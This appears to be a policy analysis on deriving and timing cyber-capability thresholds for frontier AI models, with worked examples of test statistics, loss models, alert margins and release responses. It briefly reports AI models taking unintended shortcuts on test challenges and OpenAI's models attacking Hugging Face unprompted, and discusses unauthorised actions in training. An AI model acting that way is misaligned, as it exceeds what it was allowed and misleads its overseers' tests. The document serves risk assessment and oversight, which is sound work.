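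Ruling out a low success rate takes many more attempts. At the same level of confidence, a tester would need 59 failures in a row to show that the true rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent. In AISI's work with Irregular, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 299 runs of one such task would cost about $3,000. Testers can afford that for a single task, but not always for a large set of tasks or for ranges that take days.

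Low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But attempts are often not independent. Suppose a model always succeeds against three networks out of ten and never against the other seven. Its average success rate is still 30 percent, but ten attempts on one randomly chosen network also have only a 30 percent chance of producing a success. A defender who notices the first attempt may also block the rest. But an attacker who keeps what the model learned from each failure can do better than the formula gives.

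Repeated runs on one range have the same limitation. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes at Zero Energy are good evidence that it can reliably solve that range, but they are only a sample of one for hardened networks in general, and any quirk of that network affected all 11 runs.

### What a test report must state

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a cyber threshold. A developer can nevertheless decide on a combination before testing and publish enough for others to check the conclusion. Before a threshold decision can rest on a test report, the report must state:

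- Which part of the threshold the test addresses, whether the developer is trying to rule the capability in or out, and what result it agreed in advance to accept.
- Which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how often the model refused.
- What tools, information and human help the model had, how the testers tried to improve its performance, and why they stopped.
- The limits on tokens, turns, time and money, with results at several budgets and a note of whether success was still rising at the largest.
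- The number of tasks, attempts and successes, the uncertainty, and any runs that the testers excluded. "Failed every attempt" limits the true success rate to 26 percent after ten attempts, but only to 63 percent after three.
- Which defences were on, how recent the patches were, whether anybody could respond to the attack, and any mistakes in the set-up that the testers found afterwards.
- When the flaws or solutions became public, when the model's training data ends, and whether anyone checked the records of successful runs for recalled answers and shortcuts.
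- Who ran the test, and whether anyone independent of the developer reviewed the full records.

The developer can show details that could help an attacker, such as the names of unpatched products, only to an independent reviewer. The budget, the number of attempts and the state of the defences rarely need to be secret.

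## How can a threshold be derived from the harm it is meant to prevent?

Well-run tests can show which side of a level a model is on, but not whether the level is in the right place. To justify its choice of level, a developer can start with the harm it wants to prevent and work towards a test score in five steps:

1. Choose a risk threshold, such as the largest acceptable increase in yearly losses.
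2. Describe a threat scenario, including who attacks whom, how often, and what a successful attack costs the victim.
3. Find the bottleneck, the step that now defeats most attackers.
4. Work out how much of the missing ability a model would have to supply before losses reached the limit. This is the capability threshold.
5. Find the test score that indicates this ability.

Statistics can't settle the first step, which is deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, calls this a societal question and points out that people exposed to cyberattacks haven't chosen the risk and have little influence over the companies that add to it. Companies' harm figures also differ widely. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion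 in damage, far less than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. Both definitions would need a probability to become risk thresholds. Some laws contain harm figures too.

As Koessler and colleagues recommend, the developer here uses the risk threshold mainly to set its capability thresholds, instead of comparing each new model's estimated risk with it. Outsiders can then dispute the risk estimates before a release depends on them, though the estimates themselves are no more reliable.

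### An invented example

The expected yearly loss from a given type of attack is the number of groups attacking, times the attempts each group makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss per success.

Fifty criminal groups each make four attempts a year to extort money from mid-sized companies, and each success costs the victim $25 million. If all 200 attempts succeeded, the yearly loss would be $5 billion, so each percentage point of success costs $50 million. A government decides that a new AI model may add at most $500 million to yearly losses. The largest acceptable rise in the success rate is therefore

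$500 million / (50 × 4 × $25 million) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

The groups now succeed in 5 percent of attempts, which costs $250 million a year. To succeed, a group first needs a working exploit for the victim's software, which it gets in 10 percent of attempts. It then has to do everything else, such as moving through the network and stealing data, which works half the time. Multiplying 0.10 by 0.50 gives the 5 percent.

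A model that made everything else work perfectly would raise the success rate only to 10 percent, which is below the 15 percent limit. But a model that raised the chance of getting an exploit to 30 percent would reach the limit even if it helped with nothing else. Exploit writing is therefore the bottleneck, and the capability threshold is a working exploit in 30 percent of attempts on this kind of target. The developer can't test exploit writing alone, though, because a model that also did everything else perfectly would reach the limit with exploits in only 15 percent of attempts.

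In the last step, the developer shows experts an exploit benchmark and asks what score would mean that a group using the model could get exploits 30 percent of the time. If they say 40 percent, that becomes the test score for the threshold. This is the weakest step in the derivation. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) found that no existing cyber benchmark tied particular scores to concrete threats, such as autonomous ransomware attacks. Ten months later, Jackson and colleagues still found no standard way to turn test results into probabilities.

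### Which input moves the threshold most?

In the formula, doubling the number of groups, the attempts per group or the loss per success halves the acceptable rise to five points. In practice, how much each input matters depends on how uncertain it is. The ranges below are also invented, and each row changes only one input.

| Input | Range | Acceptable rise in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 25 to 100 | 20 to 5 points |
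| Attempts per group | 2 to 8 a year | 20 to 5 points |
| Loss per success | $2.5 million to $250 million | 100 points to 1 point |
| Acceptable added loss | $250 million to $1 billion | 5 to 20 points |

The loss per successful attack affects the threshold most because its range is so wide. At the low end of the range, no model could reach the limit, while at the high end almost any useful model would. A developer with limited time should therefore study the losses from successful attacks before refining its count of criminal groups.

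The calculation so far assumes that the model changes only the success rate. An autonomous model could also let each group make many more attempts. The limit still allows total losses to rise from $250 million to $750 million, so if attempts double, the success rate can rise only from 5 to 7.5 percent, and if they triple, it can't rise at all. A threshold for autonomous attacks should therefore account for both the number of attacks a model makes possible and how often they succeed.

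Small increases in several factors can also bring losses to the same limit, because the factors multiply. If a model raised each of the four factors by 32 percent, losses would triple, although no single increase would look alarming.

### Where AI cuts an attacker's costs

The example assumed that exploit writing was the bottleneck. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for real bottlenecks by studying how attackers spend their time and money. They argued that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make slow, expensive or highly skilled stages of an attack much quicker, cheaper or easier.

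The team first analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents. From these it chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. It compared this collection to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. Analysts could track how AI changes the cost of each stage of these attacks to see whether attacks in general were becoming cheaper.

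Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated what it would cost to repeat thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the 2017 Equifax breach. They assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of the attack's total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
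|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malware or exploit | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 17.6% |

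Each stage's share of an attack's cost limits how much a model can save an attacker by helping at that stage. If weaponisation became free, an average attack would cost 36 percent less, and an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 56 percent more attacks. If installation became free, the same budget would cover only about 3 percent more. Even if the three most expensive stages were all free, an average attack would still cost more than a quarter of what it does now.

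These averages help in judging thresholds that refer to cost. Magic, an AI developer, has a threshold that includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to break critical infrastructure. On these averages, a model would have to help at nearly every stage of an attack to achieve that. An autonomous agent might do so, but a model specialised in writing exploits couldn't.

Cost shares can miss cases where a missing skill prevents an attack altogether. A Google specialist can complete every stage at some cost, but a criminal group with nobody who can write exploits may be unable to start. For that group, a model that made weaponisation free would do much more than cut costs by a third. The recorded attempts to use AI also involved the models of the time, which people used mostly for research, scripting and writing messages. Those attempts may be a poor guide to what people would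 do with an autonomous agent.

Bottlenecks also change as models improve. In March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40 percent of the team's tasks on avoiding detection and attribution, but only about 6 percent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra did better on exploitation than on avoiding detection, although the two sets of tasks differ. A developer that had derived its threshold from exploit writing alone would need to derive it again.

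Rodriguez and colleagues didn't set a limit on harm or say how much of a fall in cost would be too much. Their method identifies which abilities to test, but a developer needs another way to find the level at which they become unacceptable.

### A Bayesian network for phishing

Multiplying four numbers can't show how causes affect one another. For example, a better email filter lowers an attacker's chance of success, but attackers may respond by writing more convincing messages. Analysts can represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain factor is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. For each node, they state how probable each outcome is, given the nodes that influence it. When they enter new evidence at one node, software recalculates the probabilities at the others.

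Jackson and colleagues propose these networks as a way to set cyber thresholds, and illustrate the method with phishing. They start with a broad threshold, which is crossed when models change attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope. They narrow this to the manipulation of people, then to phishing, and finally to factors that analysts could measure. The attacker's factors include how well the model writes and how credible the message is, and the defender's include the quality of email filtering and how fast defenders adapt. The last node is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

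The report's evidence for these nodes includes an experiment in which 54 percent of people clicked on a link in an email written by an AI system that had automatically researched them. Emails from human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing emails had a 12 percent click rate. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 percent of phishing emails with no false alarms.

Jackson and colleagues present their network as an illustration and don't calculate a threshold from it. A much smaller version shows how the arithmetic works. Its numbers are invented except for the three percentages above, and it counts a click as an opened email. The company's filter lets through 10 percent of phishing emails. Using a model raises the share of the attacker's emails that are convincing from 20 percent to 80 percent. Employees open 54 percent of the convincing emails that reach them and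 12 percent of the crude ones.

- Without the model, the chance that an employee opens a given email is 0.10 × (0.20 × 0.54 + 0.80 × 0.12), or 2.0 percent.
- With the model, it is 0.10 × (0.80 × 0.54 + 0.20 × 0.12), or 4.6 percent.
- If the company then installs a filter that stops 97.25 percent of phishing emails, the chance falls to 1.3 percent.

The model more than doubles the attacker's success, but the better filter reduces it to below the original level. A threshold based only on how well the model writes would treat the model as equally dangerous with or without the better filter.

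Analysts can also reason from an effect back to its cause. If half of all phishing emails come from attackers with the model, an email that an employee has opened has about a 69 percent chance of having come from one of those attackers. By changing one node at a time, analysts can learn which ability or defence affects the outcome most, and therefore which ability deserves a threshold.

Nobody would set a limit on opened emails alone, so to derive a capability threshold, analysts would have to extend the network to harms such as stolen passwords, intrusions and financial losses, then find the writing ability at which losses pass the limit. The data become scarcer with each added node. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that nobody has a record of intolerable outcomes to check the network against. These problems are likely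 to be worse for autonomous attacks on hardened targets, which are much rarer than phishing.

### From benchmark scores to expected losses

A team led by the research organisation SaferAI has built models that convert a score into a sum of money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the models, which use the same four factors as the invented example and cover nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

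For each scenario, the researchers first estimate the four factors in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They break down the chance of success by tactic, using up to 14 from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume an attack fails if any necessary tactic fails. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

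A developer could use such a risk model in reverse, starting with the largest loss it accepts and finding the hardest benchmark task an AI model may solve before the expected loss exceeds that limit. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities. This assumption is appropriate for a capability threshold, which is meant to show when safeguards become necessary.

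The main practical obstacle is the number of estimates needed. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 from each expert, who then had to revise them after a group discussion. The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to play five different experts.

With the best AI systems of late 2025, estimated losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and fell below it in the other two, including espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that had pulled the baseline average up. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from the estimation method.

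In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could solve harder tasks. If estimated losses rise and fall like this, they can cross the limit at several scores, and the developer has no single threshold. The human estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, so they don't have this problem.

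These risk models are also limited by saturation, because their highest level is a system that solves every task in the two benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and offer them mainly for comparing scenarios and finding where experts disagree.

### Rare, very large losses

The average loss can be the same whether or not some attacks are catastrophic. In the first example, successful attacks cost $25 million on average. They might all cost about that much, or 99 in every 100 might cost $2 million and the other one $2.3 billion. The formula gives an acceptable rise of 10 points in both cases.

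In the second case, the groups achieve ten successes a year at the current rate, so the yearly chance of at least one $2.3 billion attack is about 10 percent. If the success rate rises to the limit of 15 percent, that chance becomes 26 percent, even though average losses stay within the government's limit.

Analysts may not know that they are in the second case. Over five years the groups would achieve 50 successes, and there is a 60 percent chance that none of them would be very expensive. If none were, the analysts would record an average loss of $2 million and conclude that even a model that made every attack succeed would be acceptable. But if the true share of very expensive attacks were three in 100, the average loss would be $71 million and the acceptable rise only 3.5 percentage points.

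Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at estimating such extremes and suggest modelling them separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a certain amount. A risk threshold for cyberattacks should therefore limit both expected losses and the yearly chance of a specified disaster. The stricter of the two limits should determine the capability threshold.

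### How attackers and defenders respond

Attackers change their methods when circumstances change. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data but now often just steals it. If an AI model makes an attack more profitable, new groups may take it up, and if defenders block one route, existing groups may switch to another. Analysts who consider only one route will then underestimate the losses.

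Multiplying the current number of attempts by an expected increase doesn't work for attacks that don't happen today. Amateurs don't sabotage uranium plants, for example, so the baseline is zero and any multiple of it is also zero. Analysts have to estimate the new number from scratch. The same is true for a model that attacks somebody without a malicious user, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, because there are no criminal groups to count. A developer would instead have to estimate how many times it will run the model, how often a run will lead to an unauthorised attack, and what such attacks would cost.

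Defenders respond too, often using the same AI models as attackers. Murray and colleagues left defensive improvements out of their first risk models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. That is cautious, but it overstates the harm if an AI model finds and fixes more flaws than attackers use. To account for this benefit, a developer can subtract the losses its model prevents from the losses the model adds, but the result can mislead in two ways.

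First, the benefit may not depend on releasing the model widely. If the developer can restrict the model to vetted defenders, the benefit of a wider release counts only the protection it adds to what those defenders would provide anyway.

The other difficulty is that attackers may target the companies that are not protected. In the earlier example, there were 200 attempts and 5 percent succeeded. Suppose that after a release, half of the possible victims use the model to fix their flaws, and attacks on them succeed only 2 percent of the time. The other half do nothing, and attacks on them succeed 25 percent of the time. If attackers choose victims at random, the average success rate is 13.5 percent, a rise of 8.5 points, which is within the limit of 10. But attackers can look for companies that haven't fixed their flaws. If all 200 attempts go to those companies, the success rate rises by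 20 points to 25 percent, and the rise is twice the limit. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore count only defences that are in place before the release, and assume that attackers will concentrate on companies without them.

### Compared with no AI, or with existing models?

The acceptable rise in losses also depends on the baseline. A developer can measure the rise from a world in which attackers have no useful AI, or from one in which they have the models and tools they can already get. The second baseline gives the marginal risk, which is the risk that one more model adds. Google's cyber level uses the first baseline, while Amazon's threshold counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

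Jackson and colleagues object that comparing each model with its predecessors can make a growing danger look normal. Suppose four successive models each raise attackers' success rate by four percentage points, from 5 percent to 9, 13, 17 and 21 percent. Each adds $200 million a year to losses, well below the limit of $500 million, so a developer that measures marginal risk releases all four. Compared with losses in a world without AI, the added loss is $600 million a year by the third model, which exceeds the limit, and $800 million by the fourth.

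The argument for using marginal risk is that it measures what a decision would change. If anyone can download a model that has already raised attackers' success rate to 17 percent, and a new model would raise it to 18 percent, withholding the new one prevents $50 million in yearly losses. Yearly losses at 18 percent are $650 million higher than at the original 5 percent, but this developer can't prevent most of that increase by pausing.

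The baseline without AI is therefore better for deciding where to set the capability threshold, because the harm to victims doesn't depend on how many other models could have caused it. Marginal risk is better for estimating what a pause by one company would achieve. Its baseline should include only models that attackers can use, which excludes a rival's model with strong safeguards or restricted access. Otherwise two companies could each use the other's unreleased model to justify releasing their own.

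A baseline without AI is becoming harder to measure. Murray and colleagues relied mostly on statistics from the preceding two or three years, when few attackers used AI and the best models solved only a small share of the benchmark tasks. Newer crime figures increasingly include the effects of AI. A developer can keep using the old figures, but factors such as the size of ransom payments and the quality of defences have changed since then.

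### When experts disagree

A threshold can vary widely depending on which expert's estimate is used and how the estimates are combined. In the first example, suppose three experts put the loss per success at $5 million, $25 million and $125 million. Their estimates imply acceptable rises of 50, 10 and 2 points. Averaging the three losses gives about $52 million and an acceptable rise of 4.8 points, while averaging the three acceptable rises gives 20.7 points. A developer that wanted a higher threshold could average the acceptable rises and still say it had consulted every expert.

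Murray and colleagues found this kind of disagreement among their nine experts, who differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The gap grew when the experts considered more capable AI systems. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

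Calculations like these could make guesses look more precise than they are, but Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree and correct one another. Nuclear power regulators also rely on structured expert judgement where data are lacking, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the industry took decades to refine its methods.

The reply is convincing as long as the developer publishes its inputs and method before it knows how the next model will score. An insurer with records of ransomware claims could then show that $25 million per success is too high or too low, and anyone could recalculate the threshold. Nobody can correct a phrase like "sufficient uplift" this way, because it contains no figure to check. But the threshold moved so far when the inputs changed that a developer shouldn't treat a derived score of 40 percent as meaningfully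 different from 35. The calculation is more useful for deciding which abilities to test and for detecting a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten.

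## How far before the danger point should the alarm sound?

The gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold has to be wide enough to cover both the wait until the next test shows that a model has crossed the first and the time needed to prepare the safeguards.

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs six months to build safeguards. In the worst case, its models cross the alert threshold the day after a test. The developer finds out at the next test, three months later, and finishes the safeguards six months after that. The alert threshold therefore has to be at least nine months of progress below the capability threshold.

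### The calculation

The cyber time horizon is a convenient scale for this because it has grown roughly exponentially. If the horizon doubles every D months and the two delays add up to L months, then

alert threshold = capability threshold × 2^(−L/D)

In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. At that rate, nine months is about 1.9 doublings, so the alarm must sound when models reach about 27 percent of the danger level (2^(−1.9) ≈ 0.27). The last column of this table applies the formula to a hypothetical capability threshold, a horizon of 40 hours.

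| Doubling time | Doublings in nine months | Alert threshold | If the danger level is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.1 | 46% | 18 hours |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.9 | 27% | 11 hours |
| 3 months (hypothetical) | 3.0 | 12.5% | 5 hours |

A developer that underestimates the pace of progress can lose most of its margin. If it had relied on AISI's November estimate, it would have set the alert at 46 percent of the danger level. With the horizon doubling every 4.7 months, its models would have reached that level 5.3 months later. After waiting three months for the next test, the developer would have had a little over two months to do six months' work.

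The developer can also shorten the delays. At the 4.7-month rate, testing every month instead of every three months would raise the alert threshold from 27 to 36 percent of the danger level. If testing stayed at every three months, cutting the time to build safeguards from six months to three would raise the threshold to 41 percent, and having them ready in advance would raise it to 64 percent. A higher threshold means fewer alarms about models that are still far from dangerous, so early work on safeguards is useful even if the dangerous model arrives late.

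The 27 percent applies to the horizon, not to benchmark scores, which don't grow exponentially. To set the alert on an exploit benchmark, the developer has to find out what score models get when their horizon is about a quarter of the dangerous one. If the capability threshold corresponds to a score of 40 percent, the alert score can't be calculated as 27 percent of 40.

Both thresholds must also be based on the same token budget. If a developer set its danger level using the larger budget that raised AISI's horizon estimate sevenfold, but tested for the alert using the smaller one, the alarm would come about 13 months late at the 4.7-month rate, which is longer than the margin itself. The tests must also include long enough tasks. The longest tasks in AISI's set take 12 hours, so it could barely have detected a model reaching an alert threshold of 11 hours and could not have detected one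 reaching 18.

### How Google uses alert thresholds

Google sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels. Its definition of these thresholds, like the one from February 2025, covers the wait between tests but doesn't mention the time needed to build safeguards. With tests every three months, a margin that covers only that wait would put the alert at 64 percent of the danger level.

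That could be enough for a company that only has to switch its safeguards on. Google applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and applying them is central to most of its response plans. But it also says it may choose the specific safeguards only once a model has reached that level, in which case it would still need time to build them. The framework gives no figure for its "safety buffer", although Google may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up.

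Google schedules its tests more by changes in its models than by the calendar. It fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and later versions if they have improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. This schedule helps when models arrive quickly. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) describes a model that Google announced about a month after its predecessor, Argon. A developer that tested only once a quarter could have missed one of them.

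Gemini 3 Pro is an example of a model that crossed the alert. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two sets of cyber challenges. The older set tests single skills, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, and Google focused on the 12 hardest. It ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It took unintended shortcuts on two of the 11, but Google's experts counted both because they thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

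This put the model above the alert threshold, so Google next assessed how close it was to the critical level. Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy and had already commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level and released it, keeping its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

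Having the harder test ready saved time. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and a developer that starts such a project only after an alert has to add those months to the margin. But the gap between Google's two tests was wide, since the same model solved nearly everything on one and completed nothing on the other. To judge how quickly a model is closing that gap, a developer needs intermediate results, such as the number of stages completed in each simulated attack.

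### What a sudden jump does to the margin

The formula assumes steady growth, but new models arrive one at a time and some improve much more than expected. An alert at 27 percent of the danger level allows for growth by a factor of 3.8. If a model just below the alert has a successor with four times its horizon, the successor passes both the alert and the danger level at once, and the developer gets no warning.

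Smaller jumps also reduce the time left to prepare. If the successor's horizon is twice as long, it is at 53 percent of the danger level. With a 4.7-month doubling time, the developer then has only 4.3 months to build safeguards that take six. To keep the full preparation time despite one unexpected doubling, the developer would have to halve the alert threshold to about 13 percent.

AISI could not measure how far Mythos Preview had jumped above the earlier trend, so nobody knows what margin would have been wide enough. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would have gone past an alert set at one success in ten on Zero Energy.

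Testing during training can break some jumps in capability into smaller steps. Google's framework provides for assessing intermediate versions of a model, before and after release. If the alert still comes too late, a developer can delay the release to gain the missing months. A delay doesn't protect against unauthorised actions during training or testing, so the margin matters most for this internal risk.

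### When should a developer act on a suspicion?

Even a well-timed test may leave a developer unsure whether its model is dangerous. The developer could then raise a false alarm and add safeguards or a delay that the model didn't need, or it could miss a real danger and fail to act.

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the net loss from a miss. If the developer acts, its expected cost from mistakes is (1 − p)F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is pM. Acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

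p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a needless delay costs $50 million and a miss costs $1 billion. Because a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should delay the release if the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. At 3 percent, delaying has an expected cost of $48.5 million and releasing $30 million, so the developer should release. At 10 percent, delaying has an expected cost of $45 million and releasing $100 million, so it should delay, even though there is a 90 percent chance that the delay will prove unnecessary.

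The cutoff depends on how much harm the action would prevent. If the planned safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the net loss from a miss falls to about ten times the cost of a false alarm, and the cutoff rises to 9 percent. Cheaper actions have lower cutoffs. If $1 million of extra testing would reveal the danger in time to prevent the $1 billion loss, the testing is worth buying at any probability above 0.1 percent. This is a good reason to attach further tests to the alert threshold and save expensive measures for the capability threshold.

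The cutoff also depends on whose losses count. The developer loses sales from a false alarm, while most of the damage from a miss falls on other people. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of that damage would put the ratio at 2 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, and would wait until the probability of danger exceeded 33 percent. Even if it reasoned correctly from its own losses, it could take far more risk than the public would accept.

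### What does "cannot rule out" mean?

When the evidence doesn't exclude the possibility that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), Google designates it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards as needed. Google includes a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests and threat models. OpenAI has also classified models at a higher level as a precaution when it could not rule that level out.

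Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost every model, because no set of tests reduces the probability of danger to zero. In practice, a developer that rules out a level has decided that the remaining probability is small enough to ignore. The phrase is therefore equivalent to the formula above with an unstated cutoff.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Before testing, experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would fail every test 10 percent of the time, and a harmless one would always fail. The model fails them all. The probability that it is dangerous is now

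(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 1) = 2.4 percent.

Two developers can agree about the evidence and the probability but announce opposite conclusions because they weigh misses differently. A developer that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm has a cutoff of about 5 percent, so it can rule the level out. If it considered a miss 100 times as bad, its cutoff would be about 1 percent and it couldn't rule the level out.

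The same ambiguity affects Google's decision about Gemini 3 Pro. If the 13 harder challenges were a random sample of such attacks, a score of zero would still be consistent, at the 95 percent level, with a model that could complete about one in five of them. Google judged the evidence sufficient, and it may have been, but outsiders can't tell what probability of error it accepted.

Google's wording for Argon is harder still to interpret. Google wrote in the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" its critical cyber level. Earlier Gemini models had already triggered an alert meant to signal that the level might be near, so taken literally, the statement adds little. But Google also added safeguards and restricted the release, which suggests more concern. thezvi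 also observed that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement, which works only if the people in charge follow the spirit of their rules.

A developer might reasonably hesitate to publish a cutoff of exactly 5 percent when its probabilities are rough guesses. It could instead publish a range, or state how many times worse it considers a miss than a false alarm. Either would let outsiders see whether the cutoff changed from one model to the next.

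### Objections to a wide margin

A wide margin can delay tools that defenders need. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many cyber abilities serve both attack and defence, so developers have to weigh the defensive benefits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 companies, and some critics called the restrictions overblown. Anthropic's Logan Graham claimed, according to The Decoder, that these partners found many thousands of vulnerabilities of estimated high or critical severity within weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. Other companies might have found more if they had also had access.

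But defenders can still use a model after an alert. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google withheld Argon from the public while vetted security experts used it, and that early testers found a flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google planned to give trusted defenders a version without the cyber restrictions. Such access makes a false alarm less harmful, but some harm remains because a small hospital or a volunteer software project may not be among the trusted defenders. F should include that remaining harm. If it doubled F in the earlier example, the cutoff would rise from about 5 percent to about 9 percent.

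Another objection is that people stop paying attention to an alarm that never switches off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, launched in late March 2025 (Fortune, 2025), was the first model to reach Google's cyber alert. Gemini 3 Pro also reached it, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro did too. Argon came about 18 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Argon was at the critical level and abilities had doubled every 4.7 months, the first alert came at about 7 percent of that level, much earlier than a nine-month margin requires.

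An early alarm still gives useful warning, but a single alarm can't show how the danger is growing. A developer could set several, with the first triggering harder tests, the next requiring finished safeguards, and the last restricting access. Google's framework also allows the company to raise an alert threshold when models remain far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This can make the alarm useful again, but it also gives a company a way to avoid an inconvenient alarm.

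One objection is that frequent alarms create pressure to redefine the level. Google's biological and chemical alert shows why outsiders would struggle to tell whether this has happened. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, then concluded after further analysis that it had not. It later revised its framework, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new alert threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessors on one set of biology benchmarks and showed no significant change on another, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain why it stayed below the threshold. Google kept its safeguards in place and says the revised framework reflects real-world harm more accurately.

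That may well have been an improvement, since a threshold should change when a developer learns more about the harm. A narrower margin would only postpone the argument over redefining the level until the model was closer to dangerous and the company closer to a release. A better protection is to report the next model's results under both the old and new definitions, and to publish the testing interval, the building time and the assumed doubling time. A developer that wanted to raise its alert threshold would then have to claim that progress had slowed, that it could test or build faster, or that the danger level was higher, and outsiders could check the claim.

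## What should a crossed threshold trigger?

Pausing deployment is one of several ways a developer can respond when it can't rule out a dangerous capability level. The table orders eight responses by how much of the developer's work they interrupt.

| Response | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Nothing directly, though it makes misjudging the model less likely | Misuse, theft and unauthorised actions |
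| Notice to governments | Nothing directly, though agencies can test the model and prepare | Misuse, theft and unauthorised actions |
| Stronger protection of the weights | Misuse of a stolen copy | Misuse by customers, unauthorised actions |
| Limits on internal use | Unauthorised actions during staff's everyday work, misuse by staff | Misuse by customers, theft, unauthorised actions in training |
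| General release with the strongest functions withheld | Misuse by most customers, while the restrictions hold | Misuse by customers who get round them, theft, unauthorised actions |
| Release to vetted defenders only | Misuse by the general public | Misuse through a vetted account, theft, unauthorised actions |
| Deployment pause | Misuse by customers, unauthorised actions on customers' systems | Theft, unauthorised actions inside the laboratory |
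| Training pause | Unauthorised actions in training, further growth in ability | Theft, and any use of the existing model that continues |

A developer has to choose a combination of responses that covers every route to harm, because a more disruptive response doesn't include the protection that milder ones give. Pausing training, for example, doesn't prevent theft of the weights or stop a thief from running them, so the developer also has to secure them. Staff may also keep using the newest version as an agent after its training has stopped.

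Developers usually withhold a function by training the model to refuse certain requests and adding classifiers, programs that check requests and answers. The model keeps the ability, so this protection depends on the restrictions holding. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers high-risk.

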